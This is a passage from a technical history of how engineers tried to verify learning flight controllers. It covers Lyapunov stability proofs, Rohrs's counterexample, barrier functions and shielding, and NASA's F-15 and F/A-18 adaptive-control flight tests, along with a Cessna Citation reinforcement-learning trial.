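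Moving a condition makes no new action possible, so it can't cause a forbidden one. But it can let the plan loop forever, so that a required response never comes. When several agents learn separately, even this kind of move requires rechecking that "X never happens", because it can make new combinations of their states possible.

Gordon also made the new checks faster. For example, when an agent broadens a condition to allow one more action, verifying that "X never happens" only requires checking whether the new action is X. In tests with three agents of 45 states each, which gave 91,125 combined states, her shortcut for "X is always followed by Y" was about half a billion times faster than a full check. That comparison overstates the shortcut's advantage, because the full checks took 48 minutes on average while listing every violation, more than 12,000 per run. Half of the shortcut's verdicts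 at this size were false alarms, though a false alarm only makes the agent try a different change. In another set of tests, where the changes happened to cause no violations, her more general method was about eight times faster than a full check.

By 2000, it was feasible to reverify a finite plan after each change. A neural flight controller is harder to reverify because its weights are continuous and change many times a second, and changing a weight doesn't add or delete a transition. At Ames, Johann Schumann and Pramod Gupta built something more modest, a confidence tool that estimates how uncertain a network's output is at each moment.

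The tool treats the weights as uncertain quantities and uses Bayesian statistics to work out how far the data have narrowed them down. Suppose the output is $wx$, with one weight $w$, and that past measurements at inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ had random errors of typical size $s$. If nothing else is known about the weight, its uncertainty is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{x_1^2 + \dots + x_n^2}}$$

With $s = 0.1$ and four measurements at $x = 1$, this is 0.05. The 95 per cent interval for the output is about ±0.1 at $x = 1$, but ±0.5 at $x = 5$, far from the data.

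Gupta and colleagues tested the tool in a simulated F-15 flying at 20,000 feet. The interval was narrow until a canard, one of the small surfaces in front of the wings, failed. It then widened sharply, and narrowed again as the network learned from the pilot's next commands. In another test, with a tail surface stuck two degrees out of place, Jacklin showed that high confidence coincided with small control errors.

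Engineers had replaced repeated verification of neural controllers with repeated measurement, which has limits. The failure of the canard became apparent only when the pilot moved the stick. Until a failure affects the data, the tool may report high confidence in a network that is about to be wrong. A narrow interval also does not mean that the aircraft is safe, because the tool does not compare the output with a safety requirement. Johnson, Mühlegg and Szukalski (2015), in *Consistency monitoring of Adaptive Controllers using Bayesian linear regression*, came closer to such a comparison by calculating the probability that an error lies within limits set in advance, but they too tested their method only in simulation.

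Since the late 2010s, researchers have returned to actual verification with learned certificates. They train one network to control the plant and another to act as a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that should fall as the plant approaches its target. A solver then searches for any state in which the function does not fall. If it finds one, that state is added to the training data and the cycle repeats. If it proves that no such state exists, the proof holds only inside a limited region and assumes that the engineers' equations for the plant are right to within a stated error. The search also becomes much harder as the number of variables grows, so engineers usually run it before use, on a controller with frozen weights.

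### Proving that learning stays safe

Lyapunov functions are much older than neural networks, and a person can find one by hand. For a controller with a single weight, the whole argument fits on a page.

Let $x$ be an aircraft's roll rate, and suppose that it obeys

$$\dot{x} = ax + u + d$$

where the dot means "rate of change", $u$ is the control, $d$ is a disturbance such as a gust, and $a$ is a constant that the engineers don't know. They want the aircraft to behave like a reference model, $\dot{x}_m = -2x_m + 2r$, which smoothly follows the pilot's command $r$. If they knew $a$, they could cancel the term $ax$. Instead the controller uses a weight $\hat{w}$, its current estimate of $a$:

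$$u = -2x + 2r - \hat{w}x$$

The tracking error is $e = x - x_m$, and the weight error is $\tilde{w} = \hat{w} - a$. Subtracting the reference model from the plant gives $\dot{e} = -2e - \tilde{w}x + d$. The weight learns by the rule $\dot{\hat{w}} = \gamma e x$, where $\gamma$ sets the speed of learning. Now combine the two errors into one energy:

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}e^2 + \tfrac{1}{2\gamma}\tilde{w}^2$$

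Its rate of change is

$$\dot{V} = e(-2e - \tilde{w}x + d) + \tilde{w}ex = -2e^2 + ed$$

The learning rule is chosen so that the terms containing $\tilde{w}$ cancel. Without a disturbance, $\dot{V} = -2e^2$. The energy cannot rise, so neither error can grow without limit, and the tracking error shrinks to zero. The weight may never reach $a$, because it stops changing once the tracking error is gone.

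The argument depends on all of these assumptions:

- the plant obeys exactly this equation, with no further moving parts or delays;
- $a$ is constant, and one unit of control always has the effect of one unit;
- the control surfaces can deliver whatever the controller asks for;
- the sensors measure $x$ without error;
- the pilot's commands stay within limits.

#### Gusts and leaking weights

With a disturbance, $\dot{V} = -2e^2 + ed$ can be positive when the tracking error is small, and the formula contains no term that keeps the weight bounded. If the pilot commands a roll rate of zero, then $e = x$ and the learning rule becomes $\dot{\hat{w}} = \gamma x^2$, which is never negative, so the weight can only rise. Nguyen's *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited* gives an example of this form in which the disturbance never exceeds about 11 and the state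 shrinks towards zero. Someone watching only the state would see no problem, but the size of the weight reaches about 190 after 5,000 units of time and keeps growing without limit.

A common remedy is to make the weight leak slowly back towards zero, using the rule $\dot{\hat{w}} = \gamma(ex - \sigma\hat{w})$ with a small leakage rate $\sigma$. The energy then changes at the rate

$$\dot{V} = -2e^2 + ed - \sigma\tilde{w}(\tilde{w} + a)$$

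Suppose that the disturbance is never larger than $D$ and that $a$ lies between $-A$ and $A$. Because squares are never negative, $ed \le e^2 + D^2/4$ and $-\tilde{w}a \le \tilde{w}^2/2 + A^2/2$. Therefore

$$\dot{V} \le -e^2 - \frac{\sigma}{2}\tilde{w}^2 + \frac{D^2}{4} + \frac{\sigma A^2}{2}$$

With $D = 0.2$, $A = 1$, $\gamma = 100$ and $\sigma = 0.02$, the first two terms equal $-2V$ and the last two are 0.01 each, so $\dot{V} \le -2V + 0.02$. The energy falls whenever it is above 0.01, so in the long run $e^2/2$ cannot exceed 0.01 and the tracking error stays within about 0.14. Without learning, if $a = 1$ and the pilot commanded a roll rate of 1, the aircraft would settle at a roll rate of 2, even in still air.

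In still air the original rule removed the error entirely, but with leakage the proof allows an error of up to 0.1. The bound on the weight error is about 1.4, larger than any value $a$ could have, so the proof does not show that the weight is even roughly right.

The same inequality applies to sudden damage that at most moves $a$ from one end of its range to the other. The energy jumps from at most 0.01 to at most 0.058, so the tracking error stays below 0.35 and is back under 0.15 within two seconds. The Asilomar group had wondered whether anyone could guarantee safety at every moment after a failure. That guarantee is possible in this example if an error of 0.35 is safe and the engineers knew the range of possible damage in advance.

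Engineers can rarely do such a calculation for a real aircraft. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, say that Lyapunov theory shows the errors are bounded but does not give the size of the bound or the time needed to reach it. Jacklin's slides add that engineers can calculate the bound if they include the detailed dynamics of the real system, but they lack those details after an accident. Rushby, in *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, thought it almost impossible to state useful assumptions about damage, because any part of a flight surface may come off cleanly or be left flapping.

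#### Rohrs's counterexample

By the end of the 1970s, control theorists had proofs like this one for many adaptive controllers. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) showed what happens when the first assumption is slightly wrong. NASA's Ames and Langley centres helped pay for the work.

The designer believes that the plant is $\dot{y} = -y + 2u$. In fact the control acts through a component with a short lag, so that the plant responds to $v$ instead of $u$:

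$$\dot{y} = -y + 2v, \qquad \ddot{v} + 30\dot{v} + 229v = 229u$$

The lag dies away about 15 times faster than the plant's own response, and for slow commands $v$ and $u$ are almost equal, so a designer could easily leave the lag out. If the controller feeds back the output with a fixed gain $k$, $u$ contains the term $ky$. The designer's model is then stable for any $k$ below 0.5, however negative, but the real plant is stable only if $k$ also stays above about $-17$. A drifting weight can therefore eventually destabilise the plant, even if the same drift is harmless in the model.

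Rohrs and colleagues found this in simulation. They gave the controller a constant command and added a disturbance that oscillated at 8 radians per second. The output seemed to settle into a small, steady oscillation, but the gain kept drifting until the controller became unstable. A smaller disturbance would also cause instability if it lasted, but one a tenth as large would take about 100 times as long.

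The pilot's command could also make the system unstable. At 16.1 radians per second, or about 2.6 cycles per second, the lag delays each correction by half a cycle, so the correction reinforces the error it should reduce. A command containing that frequency caused this instability even though the system's gains were still well within the range that looked safe. The controller could handle a command at 8 radians per second. The algebra in the proofs was correct, but they described a plant without the lag, and Rohrs and colleagues argued that every physical system has some such fast dynamics.

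In a note to the 1985 journal version of the paper by Rohrs and colleagues, the editor wrote that it had already "spurred much discussion". Instability in an adaptive controller had also contributed to the loss of one of NASA's X-15 rocket planes in the 1960s.

Leakage can stabilise Rohrs's example, but engineers have to find a suitable rate by trial and error. Nguyen's alternative is a different correction to the learning rule, and its strength can be calculated. The strength must be at least 0.117, and 0.426 gives a comfortable margin. But Nguyen calculated these values from the full equations of the plant, including the lag, which was therefore no longer unmodelled. Nguyen acknowledges that such remedies don't entirely remove the problem when the nature of the uncertainty isn't completely known.

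Another remedy is to keep the weights within fixed limits. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues proved that a smooth version of this tolerates unmodelled dynamics if the plant is linear and sensors can measure all of its states. This is progress on Rohrs's problem, but damage can make an aircraft's behaviour nonlinear.

Learning speed is another difficulty. Faster learning (a larger $\gamma$) improves the bound in the one-weight example, but that example assumes no delay. In one of Nguyen's simulations, a two-millisecond delay made a standard fast-learning controller unstable.

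Rushby reports that Ashish Tiwari used a computer to check the algebra for properties of one kind of adaptive controller, using Lyapunov functions. Rushby also suggested splitting the proof in two. One half would show that the conventional part of the controller keeps the aircraft stable if the adaptation is small, and the other that the adaptation stays small if the conventional part behaves well. Each half relies on the other, so the proof has to start at a moment when both conditions hold and show that neither can fail first. A machine-checked proof of this kind would rule out mistakes in reasoning, but it would not have helped Rohrs's designer, whose mistake was in the description of the plant.

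#### Bounded error and good handling

An aircraft may be unpleasant or dangerous to fly even if the proven bound is correct. A proof that the tracking error stays within 0.14 does not distinguish a constant offset of 0.14, which a pilot would soon allow for, from a rapid oscillation between −0.14 and 0.14, which might make precise flying impossible.

Pilots rate handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, from 1 for excellent to 10 for loss of control. The rating depends on how quickly the aircraft responds, how well its oscillations die away and whether a command in one direction causes movement in another. Delay matters especially, because a pilot may overcorrect when the aircraft responds late and start an oscillation.

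Gupta and colleagues examined these qualities in simulation. The damaged aircraft with a fully trained network had an effective delay of 0.026 seconds, compared with 0.005 for the healthy aircraft, and its pitch oscillations were less damped. For some failures, the network greatly reduced the aircraft's initial lurch but made no visible difference to its later response to the stick. The network could therefore reduce the error without improving the handling, and a Lyapunov proof covers only the error reduction.

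### Certifying every learner of a kind

The most ambitious idea from Asilomar was a single proof that would cover every network with a certain structure, whatever it learned. *Characterizing Software Quality Assurance Methods* (Sheldon and Mili, 2004) reported widespread agreement that existing verification technology did not apply to online learning. *Towards the verification and validation of online learning systems* (2004) proposed a general framework for reasoning about these systems, with preliminary results for particular neural networks. A general theory was hard to make useful, and the one-weight controller helps explain why.

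With that controller, the plant obeys

$$\dot{x} = -(2 + \hat{w} - a)x + 2r + d$$

Suppose the software never lets $\hat{w}$ fall below −0.5. Since $a$ is at most 1, the bracket is always at least 0.5, and $x$ stays bounded even if the learning rule is badly designed or chooses weights at random. The group wanted this kind of guarantee, but it is very weak. It allows a roll rate of $(2 + 0.2)/0.5 = 4.4$, even though the pilot never commands more than 1 and gusts never exceed 0.2. The earlier proof gave a much tighter bound because it used the learning rule. In a network with thousands of weights, limits strict enough to make every combination of weights safe may prevent it from learning much.

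Later methods keep the generality by restricting the commands sent to the plant rather than the network itself. One of them uses a barrier function, a quantity $h$ that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. If the controller always keeps $\dot{h} \ge -h$, then $h$ can shrink towards zero but never fall below it.

Suppose the roll rate $x$ must stay below 2, so $h = 2 - x$. For positive $x$, the roll rate can rise no faster than $x + 0.2 + u$, so the condition holds if $u \le 1.8 - 2x$. A filter compares each command from the learning controller with this limit and reduces any that exceed it. At $x = 0.5$ the limit is 0.8, so the filter rarely interferes, but at $x = 2$ the limit falls to −2.2. The proof does not depend on the network, so it holds for any learner.

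This guarantee depends on the plant, however. If the control surfaces can produce no more than −1.5, the filter can't keep the roll rate below 2, and the engineers have to set the limit at 1.3. If damage halves the effect of the controls, a command of −2.2 acts like −1.1 and the guarantee fails. NASA wanted a learning controller to handle this kind of emergency.

Shielding applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Before training, engineers build a finite model of the surroundings and compute which actions could lead to an unavoidable violation. The shield blocks those actions and lets the learner choose among the rest. In Gordon's terms, it permanently deletes transitions, so a verified property of the form "X never happens" still holds after any later learning. The computation must also leave at least one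 permitted action in every state, or the learner could get stuck.

A shield needs less detail about the system being controlled than a barrier function does, but its finite model must include everything the real surroundings might do. If the model assumes that a rover stops within a metre and the rover slides two metres on loose sand, the shield may allow a move that takes the rover over an edge. Better learning or a better proof can't correct this error, because both take the model's stopping distance as given, so someone has to measure how far rovers slide.

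## Flight tests of a learning neural network on the F-15

Engineers made measurements of this kind for learning flight controllers on a heavily modified F-15 at NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center in California. The aircraft had canards and a four-channel digital control system, with no mechanical link between the stick and the control surfaces. NASA used it to fly two generations of its Intelligent Flight Control System.

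### From learning coefficients to adjusting commands

The first flights ended in April 1999. According to Tech Briefs, a fixed network supplied the controller with stability coefficients at subsonic and supersonic speeds, and the aircraft reached Level 1, the best of three handling grades.

NASA then added online learning beside the fixed network. According to SpaceNews, one program estimated the real coefficients from the aircraft's motion. When these differed from the fixed network's values, a second network stored the differences in a map organised by flight condition. *F-15 IFCS Intelligent Flight Control System*, a set of slides by Bosworth, shows the controller solving a Riccati equation in flight, which is a standard way to calculate feedback gains from such coefficients.

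The coefficients this software learned had a physical meaning, so an engineer could compare them with wind-tunnel measurements. In the second generation, which flew in early 2006, the networks adjusted the commands directly instead of estimating coefficients. They used the difference between the aircraft's intended and actual responses to the pilot, so the software did not need to identify what had failed.

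### The second controller, step by step

The pilot's stick position $\delta$ goes first to a reference model, which calculates how an aircraft with good handling would respond. In roll, the desired rate $p_{ref}$ follows

$$\tau\,\dot{p}_{ref} + p_{ref} = K\delta$$

so holding the stick still gives a steady roll rate after a short lag, set by $\tau$. Burken, Williams-Hayes and colleagues give a second-order model for the pitch rate $q_{ref}$, with a chosen natural frequency $\omega$ and damping $\zeta$. Written as a differential equation, it is

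$$\ddot{q}_{ref} + 2\zeta\omega\,\dot{q}_{ref} + \omega^2 q_{ref} = K\omega^2(\dot{\delta} + L_\alpha\delta)$$

where $L_\alpha$ describes how lift changes with the angle of attack.

The remaining steps are much the same in both axes. In pitch, the error is $x_e = q_{ref} - q$, where $q$ is the measured pitch rate. Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, write the ordinary error feedback as

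$$U_{dd} = K_p x_e + K_i\int x_e\,dt + K_d\dot{x}_e$$

The network adds a command of its own, which is a weighted sum of its inputs:

$$U_{ad} = W^T B_a = w_1b_1 + w_2b_2 + \dots$$

In pitch there are seven inputs, including the pitch command, the pitch error, the roll command and the angle of attack. The controller combines everything into one desired acceleration:

$$\dot{q}_c = \dot{q}_{ref} + U_{dd} - U_{ad}$$

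Dynamic inversion turns the desired accelerations into positions for the control surfaces. The on-board model of the aircraft is $\dot{x} = Ax + Bu$, where $A$ describes how the present motion affects the next moment's and $B$ describes the effect of the surfaces $u$. Solving for $u$ gives

$$u = B^{-1}(\dot{x}_c - Ax)$$

If the model were perfect, the aircraft would follow the reference exactly. After damage $A$ or $B$ is wrong, and the network has to make up the difference. It learns from a signal $Z$, which combines the error, its integral and its rate of change, much as $U_{dd}$ does. The weights change by the rule

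$$\dot{W} = -G\,(Z B_a + L|Z|W)$$

$G$ sets the speed of learning, and $L$ sets how strongly the weights leak towards zero. The leak uses the absolute value of $Z$, because otherwise a negative $Z$ would push the weights away from zero. The software updated the weights 80 times a second.

Suppose damage halves the effect of the pitch controls, and the pilot commands a pitch acceleration of 10 degrees per second squared. The aircraft delivers 5, so the error is positive and the weight on the pitch command becomes negative. When the weight reaches −0.5, the network's output is −5. Subtracting that output raises the request to 15, and the aircraft delivers 7.5. If we ignore the other weights and the error feedback, full correction would need a weight of −1, but the engineers had limited this weight to −0.5.

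They had also simplified the network. The original design included products of its inputs, such as $xy$, but the version flown in 2006 left them out. That left 23 weights: six for roll, seven for pitch and ten for yaw. The network was much closer to the one-weight controller with a Lyapunov proof than to a large modern network. The engineers also gave the learning inputs dead zones, ranges of small error that the learning rule ignored. They flew fairly aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator, with no simulated failures, and set each dead zone at 120 per cent of the errors they saw.

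### A frozen tail surface

The F-15's stabilators, its movable horizontal tail surfaces, provide most of its control in pitch and roll. To simulate a failure, the flight computer locked the left one at its current position or at 2 or 4 degrees from it. A pitch command then produced half the expected pitching moment and a large rolling moment. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007) found in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* that moving the stick forward or back in flight produced more roll than pitch.

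Two pilots flew in formation with an F-18 and tried to hold their position precisely. Both gave the undamaged aircraft a 2 on the Cooper-Harper scale, where lower is better and ratings below 4 count as Level 1. The table gives their ratings for holding position with the stabilator frozen. Pilot B rated pitch and roll separately when the network was on.

| Stabilator frozen at | Pilot A, network off | Pilot A, network on | Pilot B, network off | Pilot B, network on |
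|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Existing position | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 pitch, 7 roll |
| −2 degrees | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 pitch, 7 roll |
| −4 degrees | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 pitch, 4 roll |

Pilot A rated the first failure 5 when he first flew it without the network, but a fault in a control channel ended that flight before he could try it with the network on. On a later flight he rated the same failure 3, both with and without the network. He had probably learned to compensate for the failure. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that the pilots were unconsciously moving the stick diagonally to cancel the unwanted roll.

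The network generally improved the pitch response. With the stabilator frozen at −2 degrees, Pilot A said the aircraft felt less sluggish and more like the healthy aircraft. Measurements supported his impression. The frequency at which the aircraft responded most strongly in pitch rose from about 2.1 to nearly 3 radians per second, and unwanted roll around that frequency fell by 30 per cent.

Pilot B gave two ratings of 7 because of a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which his corrections kept the aircraft rocking. To find the cause, the engineers put the weights recorded at the end of each task into a linear model of the aircraft and varied them one at a time. Most of the problem came from a weight that fed the roll command into the pitch axis. It reduced the unwanted pitching when the pilot rolled, but it also distorted the roll response. Setting it to zero made the roll response more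 normal but brought the unwanted pitching back.

Changing a weight in the roll network from −0.15 to −0.5 restored the roll response with no apparent drawback. The network had not learned to do this because the roll errors, even during the oscillation, were too small to exceed the dead zone. The dead zone was meant to keep the network from overreacting to small errors, but it also blocked learning that could have stopped the oscillation. A smaller dead zone would have helped in this case but could have made the system too sensitive in others.

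The pilots also tracked an F-18 through a 3g turn. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that the network made pitch oscillations more likely in this task. With the stabilator frozen at its existing position, Pilot A's rating for getting onto the target improved from 5 to 3 with the network. With the stabilator frozen at −2 degrees, however, Pilot B's pitch rating for the same task worsened from 2 to 5.

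The project aimed to improve handling by one level after a failure. Some ratings improved by that much, and others worsened by as much. The tests can't give a reliable average because there were only two pilots, and they had time to get used to the failures. Bomben and colleagues recommended using guest pilots who would face the large failures without first practising on smaller ones.

### A destabilised airframe

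The results were better for a failure that affected mainly pitch. The canards normally move with the angle of attack, which keeps the aircraft close to neutral stability. To simulate damage, the engineers multiplied this movement by a number, where 1 meant no change and more negative values made the aircraft less stable. The aircraft was barely stable without learning when the multiplier was −1.75.

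Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports the stability margins, which measure how much a control loop can change before it becomes unstable. The table gives the gain margin, converted from decibels, as the fall in the strength of the loop's response that would make the aircraft unstable. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop could tolerate, in degrees of a cycle.

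| Canard multiplier | Gain margin, network off | Gain margin, network on | Phase margin, network off | Phase margin, network on |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% | 47° | 47° |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% | 41° | 47° |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% | 28° | 41° |
| −1.5 | 18% | 44% | 17° | 46° |
| −1.75 | 7% | not flown | 12° | not flown |

At −1.5, the network more than doubled both margins. Tolerable delay increased less, from about 0.15 to 0.21 seconds, because the loop also responded faster with the network on, so a given delay took up more of each cycle.

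Bosworth calculated these margins with each weight fixed at its average from a test in which the pilot moved the stick faster and faster. The actual weights kept changing, especially after the larger failures. When the pilot repeated the stick test at −1.5, the weight on the pitch command went to its limit and the loop became stronger still. The aircraft then followed the reference model more closely, but its margin against too strong a response shrank. Bosworth warned that strengthening the loop further could eventually set off vibrations in the structure.

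The learning rule acts only on the tracking error and has no term for stability margins, so it would respond to a shrinking margin only when the aircraft began to oscillate. Bosworth suggested including the margin in the learning, or letting the reference model change so that the network would not push the damaged aircraft toward a response it could not safely produce.

### Why the Lyapunov proof did not clear the aircraft

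Larson, Burken and two colleagues write in a report that a Lyapunov proof guarantees that the tracking error and the network's weights stay bounded. They also presented the report at a conference in April 2009. The slides that Burken and Larson showed in Bangalore that same month, *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results* (Burken and Larson, 2009), say that the project had tried to prove stability by Lyapunov methods but that the result was "not conclusive".

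Both statements can be true, because the theorem covers an idealised design and the project had to clear a real aircraft for flight. The bound on the weights is easy to prove. If an input $b$ never exceeds $b_{max}$ in size, any weight larger than $b_{max}/L$ shrinks, because the leak is stronger than the learning. This follows from the learning rule alone, so it holds even for an aircraft that is out of control.

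A bound on the tracking error also depends on the aircraft behaving as the design equations assume, and Bomben and colleagues describe one way in which it did not. The first controller responded very strongly to errors and coped well with simulated failures, but it could have made the aircraft's structure vibrate. The engineers had to weaken its response, which made failures much harder to handle and meant the network had to do more. They had also added dead zones and limits on the network's weights, and real control surfaces have limited range and speed. Burken and Larson do not explain where their attempted proof failed, but a proof for the aircraft would have had to account for these features.

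Even a complete proof would have assumed that the computer carried out the equations correctly. The network ran on a single computer, while the main flight controls ran on four redundant channels with software developed to a higher safety standard. The engineers assumed that the single computer might send an extreme command at any time, so they cleared the aircraft to fly by limiting what that computer could do to it. This approach was much closer to the Asilomar group's wrappers than to any of the three options the group had discussed for networks that keep learning.

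The engineers still tested the network's software by running the same test case on the original design, the C code generated from it, and the flight hardware, and comparing the results. This could show that the aircraft carried the software they had designed, but not that the software would learn well. They also used a model of the forces on the airframe to limit the manoeuvres they flew. They had wanted to run that model on board as a safety monitor, but it needed too much memory, and they later concluded that it was not accurate enough either.

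### The floating limiter

The simplest safeguard was a set of fixed limits on the aircraft's motion. If the aircraft exceeded a limit, the flight computers switched the network off and returned to conventional control. In a simulation of a runaway pitch-up command, this safeguard tripped at 6 g, but by then the aircraft was pitching up so fast that it peaked near 10.5 g. In a similar test in roll, the safeguard never tripped. The pilots had asked for a change of no more than 2 g vertically and 0.5 g sideways from steady flight.

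The engineers therefore built a floating limiter that acted on the network's command before the aircraft had time to respond. It placed a moving window around the command, because restricting the network to small commands would have ruled out the large ones that a badly damaged aircraft may need. Inside the window, the command could change at any rate. The window moved to re-centre on the command, but only at a set drift rate. If the command reached the edge, the limiter held it there, stopped the network's learning and started a persistence counter. If the command stayed at the edge too long, the network switched off.

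For pitch, with the stabilator frozen at its existing position and the aircraft settled, Larson and colleagues list these settings:

- a window of 52 degrees per second squared;
- a drift rate of 90 degrees per second squared, each second;
- a persistence time of 0.10 seconds;
- an outer limit of 300 degrees per second squared, which switches the network off at once.

Suppose a fault makes the command jump from zero to 250, and the window's edge is 52 from its centre. The limiter at first lets through only 52. Over the next tenth of a second the edge moves up by 9, so the command reaches 61 before the network switches off. Conventional control then fades in over one second.

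The floating limiter reduced the peak of the simulated runaway from about 10.5 g to about 2.3 g, or 1.3 g above steady flight. In another simulation, with a canard failure of −0.5, the peak fell from 11 g to about 2.5 g. The load on the forward fuselage fell from over 200 per cent of its design limit to under 80 per cent.

A slower fault could change the command more before being stopped. A command that rose by 80 each second would stay inside the window and take nearly four seconds to reach the outer limit. The fixed limits on the aircraft's motion might stop it earlier, and the pilot would have more time to react.

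The limiter also restricted the pilot, who could not pull the stick back faster than the window could follow. Burken and Larson report that the limiter switched the network off 14 times in flight, but they do not say how many times the pilots engaged it, so a rate can't be calculated. Bosworth's slides, which predate the larger canard failures, attribute the safety disengagements to very aggressive flying, and Bomben and colleagues saw none during normal flying. None of these sources describes the limiter stopping a real runaway, and the evidence that it would do so comes from simulation.

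The engineers chose different drift rates for different failures, with one set for the first three seconds after the failure and another for later. The computer could choose the right set because it had created the failure itself. This would be harder in a real emergency, because something would first have to detect the damage and identify its type. The network could learn without this information, but the limiter's settings, which restricted how much the network could do, depended on it.

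The network had needed similar tuning. Bomben and colleagues wrote that the amount of tuning "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure".

Later flights tested changes to the learning method, and Burken, Hanson and colleagues compare these changes in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*. For one flight with a frozen stabilator, Larson and colleagues put the pilot's recorded movements into the simulator, and its predictions closely matched the flight. But the simulator had predicted that the 2006 canard failures would be more severe than they were, so a close match for one failure did not guarantee a close match for another.

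### A simpler controller on an F/A-18

In 2009 NASA asked industry, universities and other agencies what to try next. One suggestion was a simpler controller, which might be easier to verify. *Handling Qualities of Model Reference Adaptive Controllers with Varying Complexity* (Schaefer, Hanson and colleagues) reports flights of three versions on an F/A-18. The simplest had in effect one learned number for pitch and one for roll. The second learned the same numbers with a more complicated rule that included Nguyen's correction. The third added another learned number for each axis to deal with unwanted coupling between pitch and roll.

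In one test, the flight computer added the pilot's roll commands to the pitch commands. With the most complex version, the three pilots' ratings for holding the nose on a target returned to the level of the healthy aircraft. The test was favourable because the extra learned number in pitch could in principle exactly cancel what the computer had added.

A frozen stabilator was harder. Of the two pilots who flew this test, Pilot D gave the same ratings for holding the target with every version, whether learning was on or off. Pilot C's rating improved by one point with the simplest version but returned to its original value with the other two. The second version learned faster when the stick was near its centre, which made one of the learned numbers jump about and gave Pilot C more work. The most complex version removed this problem and greatly reduced the tracking error, but his rating did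 not improve.

Schaefer and colleagues estimated the overall improvement at roughly 50 per cent, based on the pilots' average ratings for this task. They had no measure of how much verification each version would need, so they expected, but had not shown, that a simpler version would be easier to certify. *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, by Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues, covers companion flights in which the aircraft's motions in pitch or roll died away more slowly than normal.

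*Full Scale Advanced Systems Testbed (FAST)* (Miller, 2014) reports that ten research flights in 2011 achieved improvements similar to the F-15's with a much simpler controller. The flights also revealed several ways the pilot and the controller could work against each other, and the engineers identified changes to fix these problems.

The same F/A-18 then tested a still narrower form of adaptation for NASA's Space Launch System, a large rocket. This controller adjusts the autopilot's gain, the overall strength of its response. It raises the gain when the rocket follows commands poorly and lowers it when the structure or the fuel starts to oscillate. The controller met its design objectives in six flights, completed in December 2013. However, when a pilot made aggressive manual corrections, it could respond as if they were an unwanted oscillation and reduce the gain just when the pilot wanted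 more. *Adaptive Augmenting Control Flight Characterization Experiment on an F/A-18* describes the controller as part of the rocket's baseline autopilot design. This is a step towards practical use, but for a far more restricted kind of learning than that of the F-15's network.

### Reinforcement learning on a Cessna Citation

More recent flights in the Netherlands gave the learning software a larger role. *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* (Konatala, Milz and colleagues, 2024) reports tests by the German Aerospace Center and Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) on a Cessna Citation II business jet. The Citation's controller started with no model of the aircraft and no training, whereas the F-15's network corrected a controller that already had a model of its aircraft.

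It first moved the control surfaces in a preset pattern for 20 to 25 seconds and measured what happened. From this it estimated how small changes in the controls $u$ affect the aircraft's state $x$:

$$\Delta x_{t+1} \approx F_t\,\Delta x_t + G_t\,\Delta u_t$$

It then learned to predict a total that combined its future tracking errors and control effort, and chose commands that would reduce that total. In the first successful trial, this took another 40 seconds. The controller then followed a series of pitch-rate commands for 40 seconds with its learned values fixed. In later trials, it kept learning while it flew.

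Konatala and colleagues list all 21 trials from November 2022 and August 2023, including the failures. Of the first ten, which used separate learning phases, five failed. In two of these failures, the controller had learned a model that reversed the sign of the controls' effect. All 11 trials with continuous learning succeeded, although in one the controller tracked its commands with slight oscillations. Continuous learning may have helped, but the comparison does not isolate its effect, because the researchers had also used the earlier trials to improve the test signals and the length of the learning phase.

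In the last three trials, the pilots lowered the landing gear or extended the flaps, which changed how the aircraft responded. The controller learned to follow roll commands in each case, with some oscillation when the flaps were fully extended. The pilots made each change before the controller started, and the controller kept nothing it had learned in the previous trial. The trials therefore tested whether it could learn to fly an already changed aircraft from scratch, but not whether it could recover from a sudden change in flight.

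A computer, not a pilot, also generated the commands in the Citation tests, and the controller handled only pitch or roll at any one time. The roll oscillation on the F-15 arose from the interaction between a pilot and a learning controller, so the Citation flights could not have revealed a similar problem. The Citation controller also could not take over immediately after damage, because it needed 20 seconds or more to learn its first model. Something else would have to keep the aircraft flying during that time.

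## Verifying networks that are fixed after training

Many of the difficulties with the F-15's second controller came from weights that changed in flight. The first controller used a fixed network to estimate 26 coefficients, each from three to five quantities such as speed, altitude and angle of attack. Because its weights were fixed, engineers could hope to show before take-off that no possible combination of inputs would make it produce a bad coefficient. But NASA's advice at the time dealt mostly with the inputs they had tested.

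### What NASA asked engineers to check in 2002

Mackall and colleagues gave a rule of thumb that the number of training examples should be about $W/e$, where $W$ is the number of weights in the network and $e$ is the error the engineers will accept. A network with 500 weights and an accepted error of 1 per cent would need about 50,000 examples. The examples should also cover everything that affects the network's answer, which for a landing aircraft includes the flaps and the landing gear.

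Engineers were then to compare the outputs with a valid range for each coefficient. They could also "clip" the network, replacing any output above the range with the highest permitted value. Clipping limits the size of an error for every input, but a coefficient inside its range can still be wrong for the aircraft's current speed.

Engineers use sensitivity analysis to find sudden jumps in a network's output. They calculate how quickly the output changes with an input at many points, and examine the whole boundary of the input range or a large enough sample of it.

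Rounding can also mislead engineers into concluding that a network has learned its task. If one input runs from 0 to 0.5 and another from 0 to 100,000, the computer may round a real error down to zero.

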